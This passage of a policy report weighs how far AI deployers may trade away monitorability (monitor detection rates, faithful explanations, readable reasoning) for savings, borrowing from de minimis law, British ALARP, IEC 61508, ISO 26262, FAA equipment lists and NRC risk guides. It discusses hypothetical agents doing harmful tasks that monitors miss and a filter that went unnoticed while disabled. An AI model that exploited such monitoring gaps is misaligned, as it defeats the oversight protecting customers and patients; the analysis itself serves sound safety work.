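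Many small risks can still add up to a small total. The D.C. Circuit calculated that a person would have to be exposed to more than 2,000 chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million risk, to reach a hundredth of the risk of smoking. Few people will ever use 2,000 risky dyes, but an AI system may make 2,000 decisions in a minute, so its small risks can add up much faster.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known case against ignoring tiny effects. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they leave every victim in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He made a similar point about small probabilities. If nuclear engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of catastrophic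 failure in each component, there would soon be a catastrophe, given enough components and reactors.

A developer that already expects to release many more updates has a weaker case for saying that it is responsible only for its latest one and that the first small loss was harmless by itself. The effect of each loss is also easier to establish than in Parfit's example, because a percentage-point drop in the detection rate increases expected harm even if no one notices it.

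Another objection is that any cut-off is arbitrary. Why choose one in a million and not one in 900,000? Some risk analysts use the background level of risk in everyday life as a guide, but Smith reports that the philosopher Martin Peterson and others reply that background risks vary with time and place, and that people don't always ignore them. An arbitrary cut-off seems tolerable in practice. Speed limits are also arbitrary within a range, and they work well enough as long as drivers don't set their own. It is much worse for a developer to pick its cut-off after seeing the test results.

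Peterson's definition of de minimis, as Lundgren and Stefánsson report it, depends only on an outcome's probability, not its severity. That would be a bad rule for AI because it could exclude rare disasters that account for most of the expected damage. In the earlier example, one missed payment in 10,000 led to a billion-dollar loss, and those losses made up five-sixths of the expected damage.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also imagine an analyst who has to rank paints for a playground by their health risks. Two paints are identical, except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. If the analyst ignores that risk, she ranks them equally, although the safer one is obviously better. They return to this objection in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*. The objection is a good reason not to use a threshold for ranking options, but a regulator could still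 use one to decide which losses need a full review. Exempting a loss from full review would then not justify choosing the less transparent of two otherwise identical models.

Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that would be abnormal, whatever their probability. He would drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, although he might kill someone on the way. He would not enter an innocent person in a lottery with death as one of the outcomes, even if the chance of death was lower than on the drive. A fatal accident would mean that something had gone badly wrong, whereas the fatal ticket is as normal a result of the lottery as any other. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject this theory too, and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. But even if he is right, a monitor with a known miss rate of 5 percent looks more like the lottery, because it can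 let a harmful payment through without anything going wrong.

### A one-point loss

The same one-point loss can look trivial or serious depending on what someone counts. The table assumes that the agent does something harmful in 1 task in 10,000 and that the lender gives one explanation per decision.

| | Detection rate falls from 95 to 94% | Share of faithful explanations falls from 95 to 94% |
|---|---|---|
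| One decision | Risk of undetected harm rises by 1 in a million | Risk of an unfaithful explanation rises by 1 in 100 |
| A billion decisions | 1,000 more missed cases | 10 million more unfaithful explanations |
| Ten updates with the same loss | Miss rate triples, from 5 to 15% | Unfaithful share triples, from 5 to 15% |

A one-point loss of faithfulness affects far more decisions than a one-point loss of detection, because harmful tasks are rare, but it may do less damage. The 1,000 missed cases cost $20 million at $20,000 each. The 10 million unfaithful explanations could cost almost nothing if nobody relied on them, or a great deal if doctors did. On the entitlement view, they could wrong up to 10 million people whether or not anyone relied on them, so someone who holds that view would probably want a rule closer to the Delaney Clause.

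*De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment* argues that setting a de minimis level requires considering the risk to both individuals and the population. For a widely used AI model, the population risk will usually be the stricter test. A one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer would mean about 300 cases in a country of 300 million people, which is one reason to doubt that this level of risk is negligible even for food.

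A margin needs a fixed baseline. If the developer compares each of the ten updates only with the version before it, all ten pass a one-point margin, even though the second already fails when compared with the original. Small measured declines may also be partly due to random variation in the tests, so developers need statistical methods to distinguish real losses from that variation.

### Conditions for an exemption

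An exemption for small losses could be defended if it met conditions like these:

- No law or promise to users rules out the loss, however small.
- The expected harm is trivial when the developer adds up all decisions, all types of misbehaviour and all updates since a fixed baseline.
- The estimate uses cautious assumptions and counts any loss that the tests could have missed.
- The exemption covers one version of a model for one use, and never a use where a single failure could be catastrophic.
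- No equally cheap and capable version avoids the loss.
- Someone other than the developer sets the threshold, and can withdraw the exemption.

Monitoring should also continue after the exemption. In the benzene case, Stevens pointed out that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests even for workers exposed to less than the limit, to find out whether it had set the limit too high. This is harder for AI because the loss may weaken the monitor itself. The deployer would need an independent check, such as investigating customers' complaints or having people review a random sample of cases.

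These conditions would exclude many losses that sound small. Suppose a regulator treats added harm of up to $1,000 a month as trivial. In the payments service, each point of detection is worth $20,000 a month, so the exemption would cover a total fall of only 0.05 points, far too little for current tests to measure. If a missed case cost $5 instead of $20,000, as it might in a service that recommends films, even a ten-point fall would add only $50 of harm a month. The exemption is most useful where the stakes are so low that the developer has little need to measure the loss precisely. A payments company that wants to give up a whole point of detection has to argue that the savings are worth the harm.

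## When is a larger loss tolerable in return for savings?

For decades, British safety inspectors have had to decide whether to accept an employer's claim that a precaution costs too much for the harm it prevents. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, makes that decision.

### Three bands of risk

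HSE sorts risks into three bands. It rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. People put up with tolerable risks in return for benefits, provided that someone assesses the risks properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them from time to time. Broadly acceptable risks are about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life, and HSE doesn't usually ask for further action unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. Lower production costs count as a benefit, so the savings from a cheaper AI model could in principle justify a tolerable risk.

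The boundaries are annual risks of death for one person. The upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) explains the difference by assuming that workers accept more risk because they benefit directly from the activity. The lower boundary for the public is 1 in a million in the British nuclear industry, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

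Few industries come near the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming and forestry died on the job, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. Oil & Gas UK adds that a decision about one safeguard rarely changes a site's total risk by much. Most disputes are therefore about how much more the operator should do about risks in the middle band.

The bands combine two ideas about fairness. The upper limit gives everyone the same minimum protection, much as a floor on faithfulness would. Below that limit, HSE mainly weighs costs against benefits, as a harm-based limit does. HSE found that using only rights to protection can lead to enormous spending on unlikely worst cases, while using only cost-benefit analysis sets no upper bound on the risk one person may have to bear.

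An AI deployer can't simply copy the numbers, because they describe the risk of death, whereas a bad payments agent loses people's money and an unfaithful refusal letter misleads an applicant about her loan. HSE first developed the bands for nuclear power, and it warned in its 1992 account, which the nuclear regulator ONR still publishes, that other industries might not have the same limits. People may also tolerate less risk than the numbers suggest. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, Britain began licensing adventure centres, although the historic risk of death was low and the government normally licensed only much more dangerous activities.

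### Gross disproportion

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, takes its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave it in place only after showing that this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In the American benzene case, by contrast, the regulator had to prove that the risk was significant.

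Ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a safeguard as soon as it costs more than the harm it prevents. ALARP requires the safeguard until the cost is several times greater. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At £1,336,800 per death, the expected loss from deaths is

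20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684

Injuries bring the total to about £9,300. Because an explosion would be so destructive, HSE multiplies this by a disproportion factor of 10, which means the company might reasonably have to spend up to £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

There is no official formula for the factor. HSE says its nuclear inspectors used rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The factor grows with the risk because one of the judges in *Edwards* said that cost should count for less as the risk increases.

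The payments service can use the same test if it treats its saving as the cost of keeping the more transparent agent. The cheaper agent saves $60,000 a month, and each point of detection lost adds $20,000 of harm. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a loss of up to 3 points is acceptable. If the saving must be at least 2 times the harm, the limit falls to 1.5 points. A factor of 3 lowers it to 1 point, and a factor of 10 to 0.3 points. The limit therefore depends as much on the choice of factor as on the estimate of harm.

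HSE chose its factors for deaths and injuries, and they may be too strict for money. The strongest reason to use such a factor here is that the company keeps the saving while its customers suffer the losses. If the company promptly repaid every customer in full, it would bear most of the harm, and a factor close to 1 would be easier to defend.

Two of the British rules on counting costs would matter a lot to AI companies. HSE treats a firm's ability to afford a safeguard as irrelevant, so a start-up couldn't defend an opaque model by saying that a better one would bankrupt it. The rail regulator's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025) tells companies to judge each activity separately, without adding up the cost of a precaution across all their equipment. (SFAIRP, "so far as is reasonably practicable", means the same as ALARP.) Under this second rule,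 a payments company couldn't refuse to monitor its largest transfers on the grounds that monitoring every transfer would cost too much.

### Giving up an existing safeguard

ALARP decisions are usually about adding a precaution, but making deployment cheaper often means removing one. Oil & Gas UK rejects a common argument for doing so, known in the industry as "reverse ALARP". The argument is that an operator need not repair a broken safeguard on an old platform if the platform has only a few years left and the repair would cost far more than the harm it would prevent. Oil & Gas UK reasons that the operator installed the safeguard, so repairing it must be good practice, which operators have to follow. They can give up the safeguard if the original reason for it has gone, for instance if the hazard no longer exists.

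Read together, two sentences in HSE's general guidance for inspectors forbid a firm to save money by rejecting a safer option that is reasonably practicable, but don't oblige it to pay for a safer option at any price. The first tells firms with several options whose costs are not grossly disproportionate to choose the one with the lowest remaining risk. The second, which sounds stricter on its own, states that the law "rules out HSE accepting a less protected but significantly cheaper option".

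The same guidance lets firms relax their controls when circumstances change, as long as the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* also lets a firm do less if good evidence shows that a hazard is much smaller than people thought, or drop from a higher standard it set for itself to the accepted one. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of major hazards that has since been withdrawn, said that relaxation would be "exceptional".

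The rail regulator, ORR, usually accepts the removal of a control only if circumstances or the understanding of the hazard have changed, or if the cost of keeping the control is "clearly grossly disproportionate" to the risk it removes.

ORR's rule seems better than a flat ban. Oil & Gas UK infers that a safeguard is good practice because somebody installed it, but HSE rejects much the same inference when it says that a few employers' high standards don't become compulsory for everyone. Suppose two payments companies have identical agents and customers, but only one has bought a monitor, which costs $1 million a month and prevents $20,000 of harm. Under a flat ban, that company would have to keep paying for the monitor, although its customers are hardly any safer than the other company's. The ban would also discourage companies from trying new safeguards, because they could never remove one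 that proved nearly useless.

There are still good reasons to distrust a company that makes this argument. It profits from the answer and usually does the calculation itself. It can let a safeguard fail through neglect, then argue that repairing it would cost too much. A safeguard against rare disasters will also look useless in most years. ORR's word "clearly" helps because it means a close result should favour keeping the control.

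Under any of these rules, a developer that makes its model's reasoning less readable needs a justification other than a smaller computing bill, which doesn't count as a change in the hazard. One possible justification is a new monitor that catches the same misbehaviour from the model's actions alone, because ORR accepts that a company may remove one control when another now serves the same purpose.

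HSE's permission to drop a self-imposed standard is harder to apply to monitorability. A factory that drops its own higher standard can fall back on an accepted one, but nobody has established an accepted level of monitorability. Most of the transparency in today's models exists because developers chose to provide it or the technology happened to produce it. If this permission applied without an accepted standard, a developer could remove all of that transparency. HSE's approach to new technology is more suitable. Where no good practice exists, a firm compares the risk with the cost from first principles, with a presumption in favour of the safeguard.

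### Much cheaper, almost as good

Health economists have made a better case for accepting a loss. They measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as less. Suppose a cheaper treatment saves $1,000 per patient but gives each of them 0.005 fewer QALYs, about two days of healthy life. If the health service can gain a QALY elsewhere for $50,000, the $1,000 buys 0.02 QALYs, four times what each patient loses. Insisting on the better treatment would then leave patients as a whole less healthy.

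*Much cheaper, almost as good* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) searched studies from 2002 to 2007 for real treatments like this, defined as those that were worse than the alternative but saved at least $100,000 for each quality-adjusted life year lost. Only nine of 2,128 comparisons (0.4 percent) qualified. They described eight innovations, one of which involved sterilising and reusing equipment. Savings ranged from $122 to almost $12,000 per patient, and losses from about eight hours to a week of healthy life. A 2010 Marginal Revolution blog post about the study, also titled *Much cheaper, almost as good*, called this scarcity "part of the problem behind health care cost control".

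The figure of 0.4 percent may be low because researchers seldom looked for such treatments. *New and Dis-Improved* (2004) pointed out that clinical research concentrated almost entirely on innovations that improved quality or left it unchanged, and that nobody had systematically considered when doctors should accept a cheaper treatment that was slightly worse. AI developers, by contrast, constantly look for cheaper models but seldom measure how the savings affect transparency.

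The medical argument depends on how the savings are used. A public health service with a fixed budget can spend them on other patients, but an AI company may keep them as profit or cut its prices, and neither protects the people a weaker monitor puts at risk. A deployer that relies on this argument should therefore have to say what it will do with the savings. The payments company could make a good case if it spent $30,000 of its $60,000 saving on fraud checks that prevented more harm than the cheaper agent caused.

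Even then, the savings may go to different people from those who bear the loss, and many people would object more to losing something they have than to never having had it. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted about twice as much money to give it up as others were willing to pay for one. If people feel the same way about safety, removing a safeguard should require a larger saving than the amount they would have paid to add it. A disproportion factor of 2 would have roughly that effect.

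This finding only weakly supports a stricter rule in AI. The preference for what one already has may be a bias, and most people don't know which version of a model decides their loan, so they can hardly be attached to it. Reliance is a better reason for a stricter rule, because doctors who have spent a year learning when to trust a model's explanations may keep trusting them after the hospital switches to a less faithful version. A hospital that had never offered explanations would not have created that danger.

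### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to apply tolerable-risk limits to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024, companies were already setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. But the companies did not appear to have risk thresholds, which limit how likely a particular harm may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, conditions that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

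A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because harm depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, as well as on what the model can do. But Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommended that companies choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds.

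The same method could produce a minimum for monitorability. If the payments company tolerates $160,000 of undetected harm a month, and each missed case causes $20,000 of harm, it can miss at most 8 cases. With 100 harmful cases a month, the monitor has to catch 92 percent of them. The company's engineers can then test each version against that minimum without estimating the damage again. But they have to track the number of harmful cases, because the minimum rises to 96 percent if that number doubles to 200.

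Setting the tolerable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to see its results first and then decide they are good enough. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. They also report disagreement about ALARP. Supporters say it encourages continuous improvement, while critics consider it vague and overcautious. The payments example supports the complaint about vagueness, because changing the factor from 2 to 10 cuts the permitted loss to a fifth.

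Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still listed unsolved problems at every stage from setting risk criteria to deciding on deployment. They warn that emerging AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it. They deliberately propose no solutions.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

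One practice that could undermine it is judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If a fraudster can already get the same help from a free model, another model that offers it may add little harm.

The argument is much weaker for monitorability. If one company sells a payments agent whose misbehaviour is hard to detect, that doesn't make a weak monitor any safer for another company's customers. The rival matters only if those customers would switch to its cheaper, less transparent agent. In that case, forgoing the saving to keep a stronger monitor might protect nobody, but the company should have to show that its customers would switch.

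Comparisons with rivals can also lower the standard indefinitely. Suppose two companies both start with a detection rate of 95 percent, and each allows itself to fall 2 points below the other's latest version. The first releases an agent at 93 percent, the second responds with one at 91, and so on. After ten releases, all within the rule, detection is down to 75 percent and the share of harmful cases missed has risen from 5 to 25 percent. A company that compares each release only with its own previous one has the same problem. A fixed baseline would solve it.

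A disproportion test is less vulnerable to this. If every release saves at least three times the harm it adds, all the releases together save at least three times their combined harm. But the test still lets total harm grow without limit as long as the savings grow too, and it fails if the deployer records each small loss as zero because its evaluations couldn't detect it. The deployer therefore also needs an upper limit on total risk.

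In *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects a new installation to be no riskier than the best existing one with a comparable function. HSE also warns in its general guidance that a practice isn't necessarily good just because a whole industry follows it. For AI, this would mean comparing a new model with the most monitorable one that can do the same job, which would tend to raise standards. But the most monitorable model might be far more expensive, so the comparison should start the argument about cost rather than set an automatic limit.

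### A hospital's choice

The hospital from the start of the report could run its diagnostic model at a third of the present cost, with about the same accuracy but less faithful explanations. Suppose the model diagnoses 100,000 patients a year at a cost of £4.5 million, and two of them die because the model was wrong and the doctor didn't notice. With the cheaper version, doctors would notice fewer mistakes and three patients would die.

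For the average patient, the annual risk would rise from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 33,000, which is in the tolerable band for the public. But HSE also considers the people most exposed to a risk. If half of the deaths occur among 12,000 patients with complicated illnesses, their risk rises from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 8,000. That is above the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the hospital can't give them the cheaper version, whatever it saves. (HSE's limit applies to risks that society imposes on people for the general good. Patients benefit from a diagnosis, but not from the extra risk that the hospital takes to save money.)

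The next step is to look for a cheap repair. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn note about major-accident hazards, has operators ask what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they haven't done it. The hospital could pay for further training, as Anwar and colleagues did to restore monitorability, or let the model write longer explanations. Suppose the repair costs £300,000 a year and prevents half of the added deaths. The hospital could also keep the present model for the 12,000 patients at high risk.

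| Option | Annual cost | Deaths a year | Risk for the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model for everyone | £4.5 million | 2.0 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Present model for the high-risk group, repaired model for the rest | £2.1 million | 2.25 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Repaired model for everyone | £1.8 million | 2.5 | 1 in 9,600 |
| Cheaper model for everyone | £1.5 million | 3.0 | 1 in 8,000 |

HSE recommends starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next safest only if the first isn't reasonably practicable. This example values preventing a death at £2 million, a little above the £1.65 million that HSE used in 2008. Compared with the mixed arrangement, keeping the present model for everyone prevents a quarter of a death a year, worth £500,000, but costs £2.4 million more, nearly five times the benefit.

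That would be grossly disproportionate at a factor of 3 but not at 10. A lower factor seems reasonable because the added risk falls on the other 88,000 patients, whose risk rises only from 1 in 88,000 to about 1 in 70,000. The hospital could therefore probably defend the mixed arrangement.

The hospital couldn't justify trying to save more than the mixed arrangement does. Even without the upper limit, switching everyone to the repaired model would save about £300,000 but add £500,000 of harm. Skipping the repair as well would save another £300,000 but add £1 million of harm. The case for the repair doesn't depend on the price of the present model. If that model had cost £40 million, the hospital would have a much stronger case for replacing it, but would still have to pay for the repair.

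Without a repair or a high-risk group, the choice would be between the present model and the cheaper one. Switching would save £3 million and add one death, valued at £2 million. The switch would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test but fail ALARP, because a saving 1.5 times the value of the added harm isn't grossly disproportionate to it.

The case for the mixed arrangement also depends heavily on the estimate of added deaths. HSE warns in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the mixed arrangement actually added three-quarters of a death a year, keeping the present model would cost only 1.6 times the value of the harm it prevented, and the hospital would have to keep that model for everyone.

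## How do product-safety rules limit the loss of detection and warning?

The hospital's decision depended on how many of the model's mistakes doctors would still notice. Engineers have long faced a similar problem with gas detectors, cockpit instruments and the sensors in car engines. A broken gas detector harms people only if gas also leaks. Standards bodies and regulators have set numerical limits on how much such devices may miss and how long people may go without them.

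### Diagnostic coverage

A gas detector stuck at "no gas" looks exactly like a working one. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, manufacturers deal with this partly by building in automatic self-tests. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a device's dangerous failures that these tests detect.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 detectors around the clock, and each gets stuck once in a million hours on average. That makes about 88 dangerous failures a year. With coverage of 90 percent, the self-tests reveal 79 of them, and 9 stay hidden until somebody tests the detector by hand. If that happens once a year, a hidden failure lasts six months on average. Ignoring repair time, the chance that a particular detector is dead when gas leaks is

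failure rate × (1 − coverage) × half the time between manual tests

or 0.000001 × 0.1 × 4,380 hours = 0.00044, about 1 in 2,300.

The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the more a function has to reduce a risk, the higher the level it needs. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the range of allowed failure rates at each level for functions that are needed only occasionally. At SIL 1, a function may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 times it is needed. At SIL 4, the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

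| Diagnostic coverage | Hidden failures a year | Chance that a detector is dead when needed | Level by probability | Highest level for one complex detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | 1 in 570 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 in 2,300 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 in 23,000 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |

Raising coverage from 90 to 99 percent cuts the number of hidden failures to a tenth, which is enough to move up one level. The company could get the same improvement by keeping 90 percent coverage and testing each detector by hand every five weeks.

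The levels in the final column are lower because IEC 61508 doesn't let a manufacturer claim a high level from a calculated probability alone. As Schneider Electric's *Hardware Fault Tolerance (HFT) and Safe Failure Fraction (SFF)* explains, the highest possible level also depends on how many hardware faults the system can tolerate and on its safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are harmless or detected by self-tests. The table assumes that no failures are harmless, so this fraction equals the coverage. The limits are stricter for complex devices, such as those with microprocessors, than for simple devices, which PR electronics, a maker of industrial electronics, describes as having well-defined failure modes. A complex detector with a safe failure fraction of 90 percent can reach only SIL 2 alone, but it can reach SIL 3 if a second detector can take over.

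A language model is far more complex than a microprocessor, and its failure modes are much less well defined. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't rely on a single monitor for a high-stakes use just because the monitor did well in tests.

### More detection for higher stakes

Car makers have their own version of the standard, ISO 26262, which grades electronic functions from A to D. The grade depends on how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation occurs and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes the single-point fault metric as the likelihood-weighted percentage of single defects the system can tolerate. A defect counts as tolerable if a safety mechanism catches it before it causes danger. Grade A has no target for this metric, while the target is at least 90 percent for grade B, 97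 percent for C and 99 percent for D.

If a regulator set the same tiers for AI monitors, a monitor could miss at most 10, 3 or 1 cases in every 100, depending on its tier. The payments service's current monitor catches 95 percent, so it would qualify for grade B but not C. Its cheaper agent, with a detection rate of 90 percent, would only just qualify for B.

However, a percentage doesn't limit how many failures get through, so ISO 26262 also sets a target for the absolute rate of dangerous failures. For grade D, the target is fewer than 10 in a billion hours. A minimum detection rate for an AI monitor needs a similar addition, such as a limit on the estimated number of missed cases.

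The safety mechanism can also fail. The engineering blog Systems Synapse gives the example of a spare sensor that breaks without anyone noticing. The car drives normally until the main sensor breaks too, and then it has no backup. Engineers call the unnoticed failure a latent fault. ISO 26262 has a separate metric for such faults, with targets of 60 percent for grade B, 80 percent for C and 90 percent for D.

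Anthropic had something very like a latent fault when a setting disabled its filters on contractors' conversations for almost a year. A disabled filter raises no alarms, just like a working filter when nobody misbehaves. A deployer can tell whether a monitor is working by regularly feeding it planted examples of misbehaviour and checking that it flags them.

### Flying with a broken instrument

An aircraft normally may not take off unless everything installed on it works. A minimum equipment list names the exceptions, which are items that may be out of order for a limited time and under set conditions. The list can include de-icing equipment, because a plane doesn't need it on a flight that avoids icy conditions, but it doesn't include wings or engines.

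The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the repair deadlines in *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). Category A items have individual deadlines. An airline has 3 days to repair a category B item, 10 days for C and 120 days for D, not counting the day the fault was discovered. The airline can extend a B or C deadline once without asking first, but it must tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the extension can't be longer than the original period. The FAA can withdraw this privilege if an airline abuses it.

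The conditions for flying with broken equipment have to be specific. The FAA won't approve an airline's list that lets an instrument stay broken "unless required" by regulations. An acceptable entry for distance-measuring equipment, which tells pilots how far they are from a radio beacon, would allow flights without it only below 24,000 feet. An airline's list can be stricter than the FAA's master list for that type of aircraft, but not looser.

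Anyone who wants to add an item has to describe the effect of flying without it, the extra work for the crew and the next most critical failure. The last requirement would be good for AI too. For example, a payments company whose reasoning monitor has stopped working should ask what would happen if the fraud check failed next.

A similar list for the payments agent might let it keep working for three days without its monitor, provided that people approved any transfer of $1,000 or more. For anything not on the list, the default would be to stop the agent. Setting these rules in advance would be much better than deciding during an outage, when stopping costs money and nobody has yet seen any harm.

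Minimum equipment lists are a poor precedent for permanently giving up monitorability in exchange for savings, though. The FAA says the lists are not a way to fly indefinitely with broken equipment. A company that switches to a model with less readable reasoning has no repair planned, so the switch is more like changing the aircraft's design. The lists' repair deadlines would suit a developer that releases a less monitorable model and promises a better monitor later. If the monitor weren't ready by the deadline, the developer would have to withdraw the model.

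### Permanent changes at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows permanent changes that add risk. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets limits on the added chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Added chance of core damage per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
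| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

For accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency services can protect people nearby, each limit is ten times stricter. The NRC describes the boundaries as approximate and examines requests more closely as they approach one.

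The NRC considered letting operators remove any measure that wasn't needed for adequate protection and that either did little to reduce risk or cost too much for its benefits. It chose instead to permit only small increases in risk, because its risk estimates were uncertain and new safety issues kept emerging even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI, a much younger industry with worse risk estimates.

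The limit on total risk also stops a long series of small increases. Suppose a plant's total risk of core damage is 5 in 100,000 a year, and each change adds 9 in a million. Five changes bring the total to 9.5 in 100,000. A sixth would take it over 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would normally refuse. The limit is less strict for changes that add under 1 in a million, but operators have to track the combined effect of past changes, including those not yet in their risk model. If the total appears to be well above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the operator to look for ways to reduce it.

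Operators can bundle changes that add risk with others that reduce it, but they shouldn't accept more risk from likely events in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones. For a payments company, better detection of a rare type of fraud couldn't make up for worse detection of forged invoices, which arrive every week. A regulator that looked only at total expected damage might allow that trade.

A small calculated risk isn't enough for approval either. The change also has to preserve defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. The NRC asks operators to consider seven aspects of this, and three are especially relevant to monitoring AI:

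- Operators shouldn't rely too much on procedures and staff to make up for weaker built-in protection.
- A change shouldn't make it easier for one cause to disable several safeguards at once.
- A risk calculation can't be the only evidence that the layers remain in reasonable balance.

The NRC's caution about relying on staff seems wise for AI agents too, since most of the human testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through. Many AI companies would be tempted to replace readable reasoning with human approval of the agent's actions.

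### Equipment that is out of service

Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers how long safety equipment may be out of service and how often operators have to test it. In the 2011 edition, NRC staff calculate the added risk of an outage as

(annual risk with the equipment out − normal annual risk) × length of the outage in years

They treat the result as small if the added chance of core damage is below 1 in a million for a single outage. Suppose the annual risk is normally 2 in 100,000 but would be 12 in 100,000 without a particular pump. The difference is 1 in 10,000, so the pump can be out for up to a hundredth of a year, or about three and a half days. If the pump were twice as important, the limit would be half as long. (The NRC replaced this edition with NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021).)

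A limit for each outage doesn't limit the number of outages. Twelve outages a year that each add 1 in a million to the risk would add 12 in a million in total, which is above the boundary of 10 in a million in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Operators who ask for a longer permitted outage therefore have to meet both the limits for each outage and the limits on the yearly increase in risk.

The payments company could use the same formula. Its monitor catches 95 harmful cases a month, each of which would otherwise do $20,000 of damage, so an outage costs about $63,000 a day. If the company tolerates $50,000 of added harm per outage, the agent can run without its monitor for about 19 hours. That is far less than the three days in the imagined equipment list, so copying a deadline without considering the stakes can be dangerous.

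Nuclear operators can reduce the added risk with compensating measures, such as testing a backup pump before they take the main one out of service. They have to calculate the risk with and without the measure, and they can't count one they already rely on. This rule would prevent a common kind of double counting in AI. If the payments company has always had a fraud check, its existing risk estimate should already include that check. The company could then count a new check as making up for a weaker monitor, but not the existing one.

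The guide also warns against using a calculation that assumes a constant failure rate to justify ever longer gaps between equipment tests. Equipment may start to fail more often if operators wait too long between tests, and the NRC has no data on when this begins. A developer that has found little loss of monitorability from running a model's layers twice has no better basis for assuming the loss would stay small if it ran them ten times.

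### Warning lights in cars

American cars have had to monitor their own emission controls since the 1996 model year. The federal rules for on-board diagnostics generally require a dashboard light to warn the driver before a fault raises emissions above 1.5 times the standard. Manufacturers can choose how to detect the fault, as long as the light comes on in time.

This approach would suit AI deployers that use different monitoring methods. If the payments company has accepted 5 missed cases a month, a similar rule would require an alert before the number exceeded 7.5, a detection rate of 92.5 percent. A car's computer can infer rising emissions from its sensors, but the company can't count the cases its monitor misses, so it would have to estimate them from planted cases, customer complaints or an independent audit.

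California's rules also cover how often the diagnostics run. Many of the main checks, including the one on the catalytic converter, have to run on at least about a third of trips that meet certain conditions. AI deployers should likewise report what share of tasks their monitors check. A monitor that catches 95 percent of the misbehaviour in the tasks it checks will catch only 9.5 percent overall if the deployer runs it on one task in ten to save money.

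### Unreasonable risk in consumer products

Most consumer products have no fixed limit on the loss of detection and warning. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can set a safety standard if it is reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury". Courts decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the severity and likelihood of the injury against the standard's burden on manufacturers and consumers.

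A federal appeals court applied this test to lawn mowers in *Southland Mower v. CPSC* (1980). The CPSC estimated that mower blades injured about 77,000 people a year. Its standard required a control that detects when the user lets go of the handle and stops the blade within three seconds. The court upheld that requirement but rejected a test of whether a foot could reach the blade through the discharge chute, because the CPSC had too little evidence that people were getting hurt that way.

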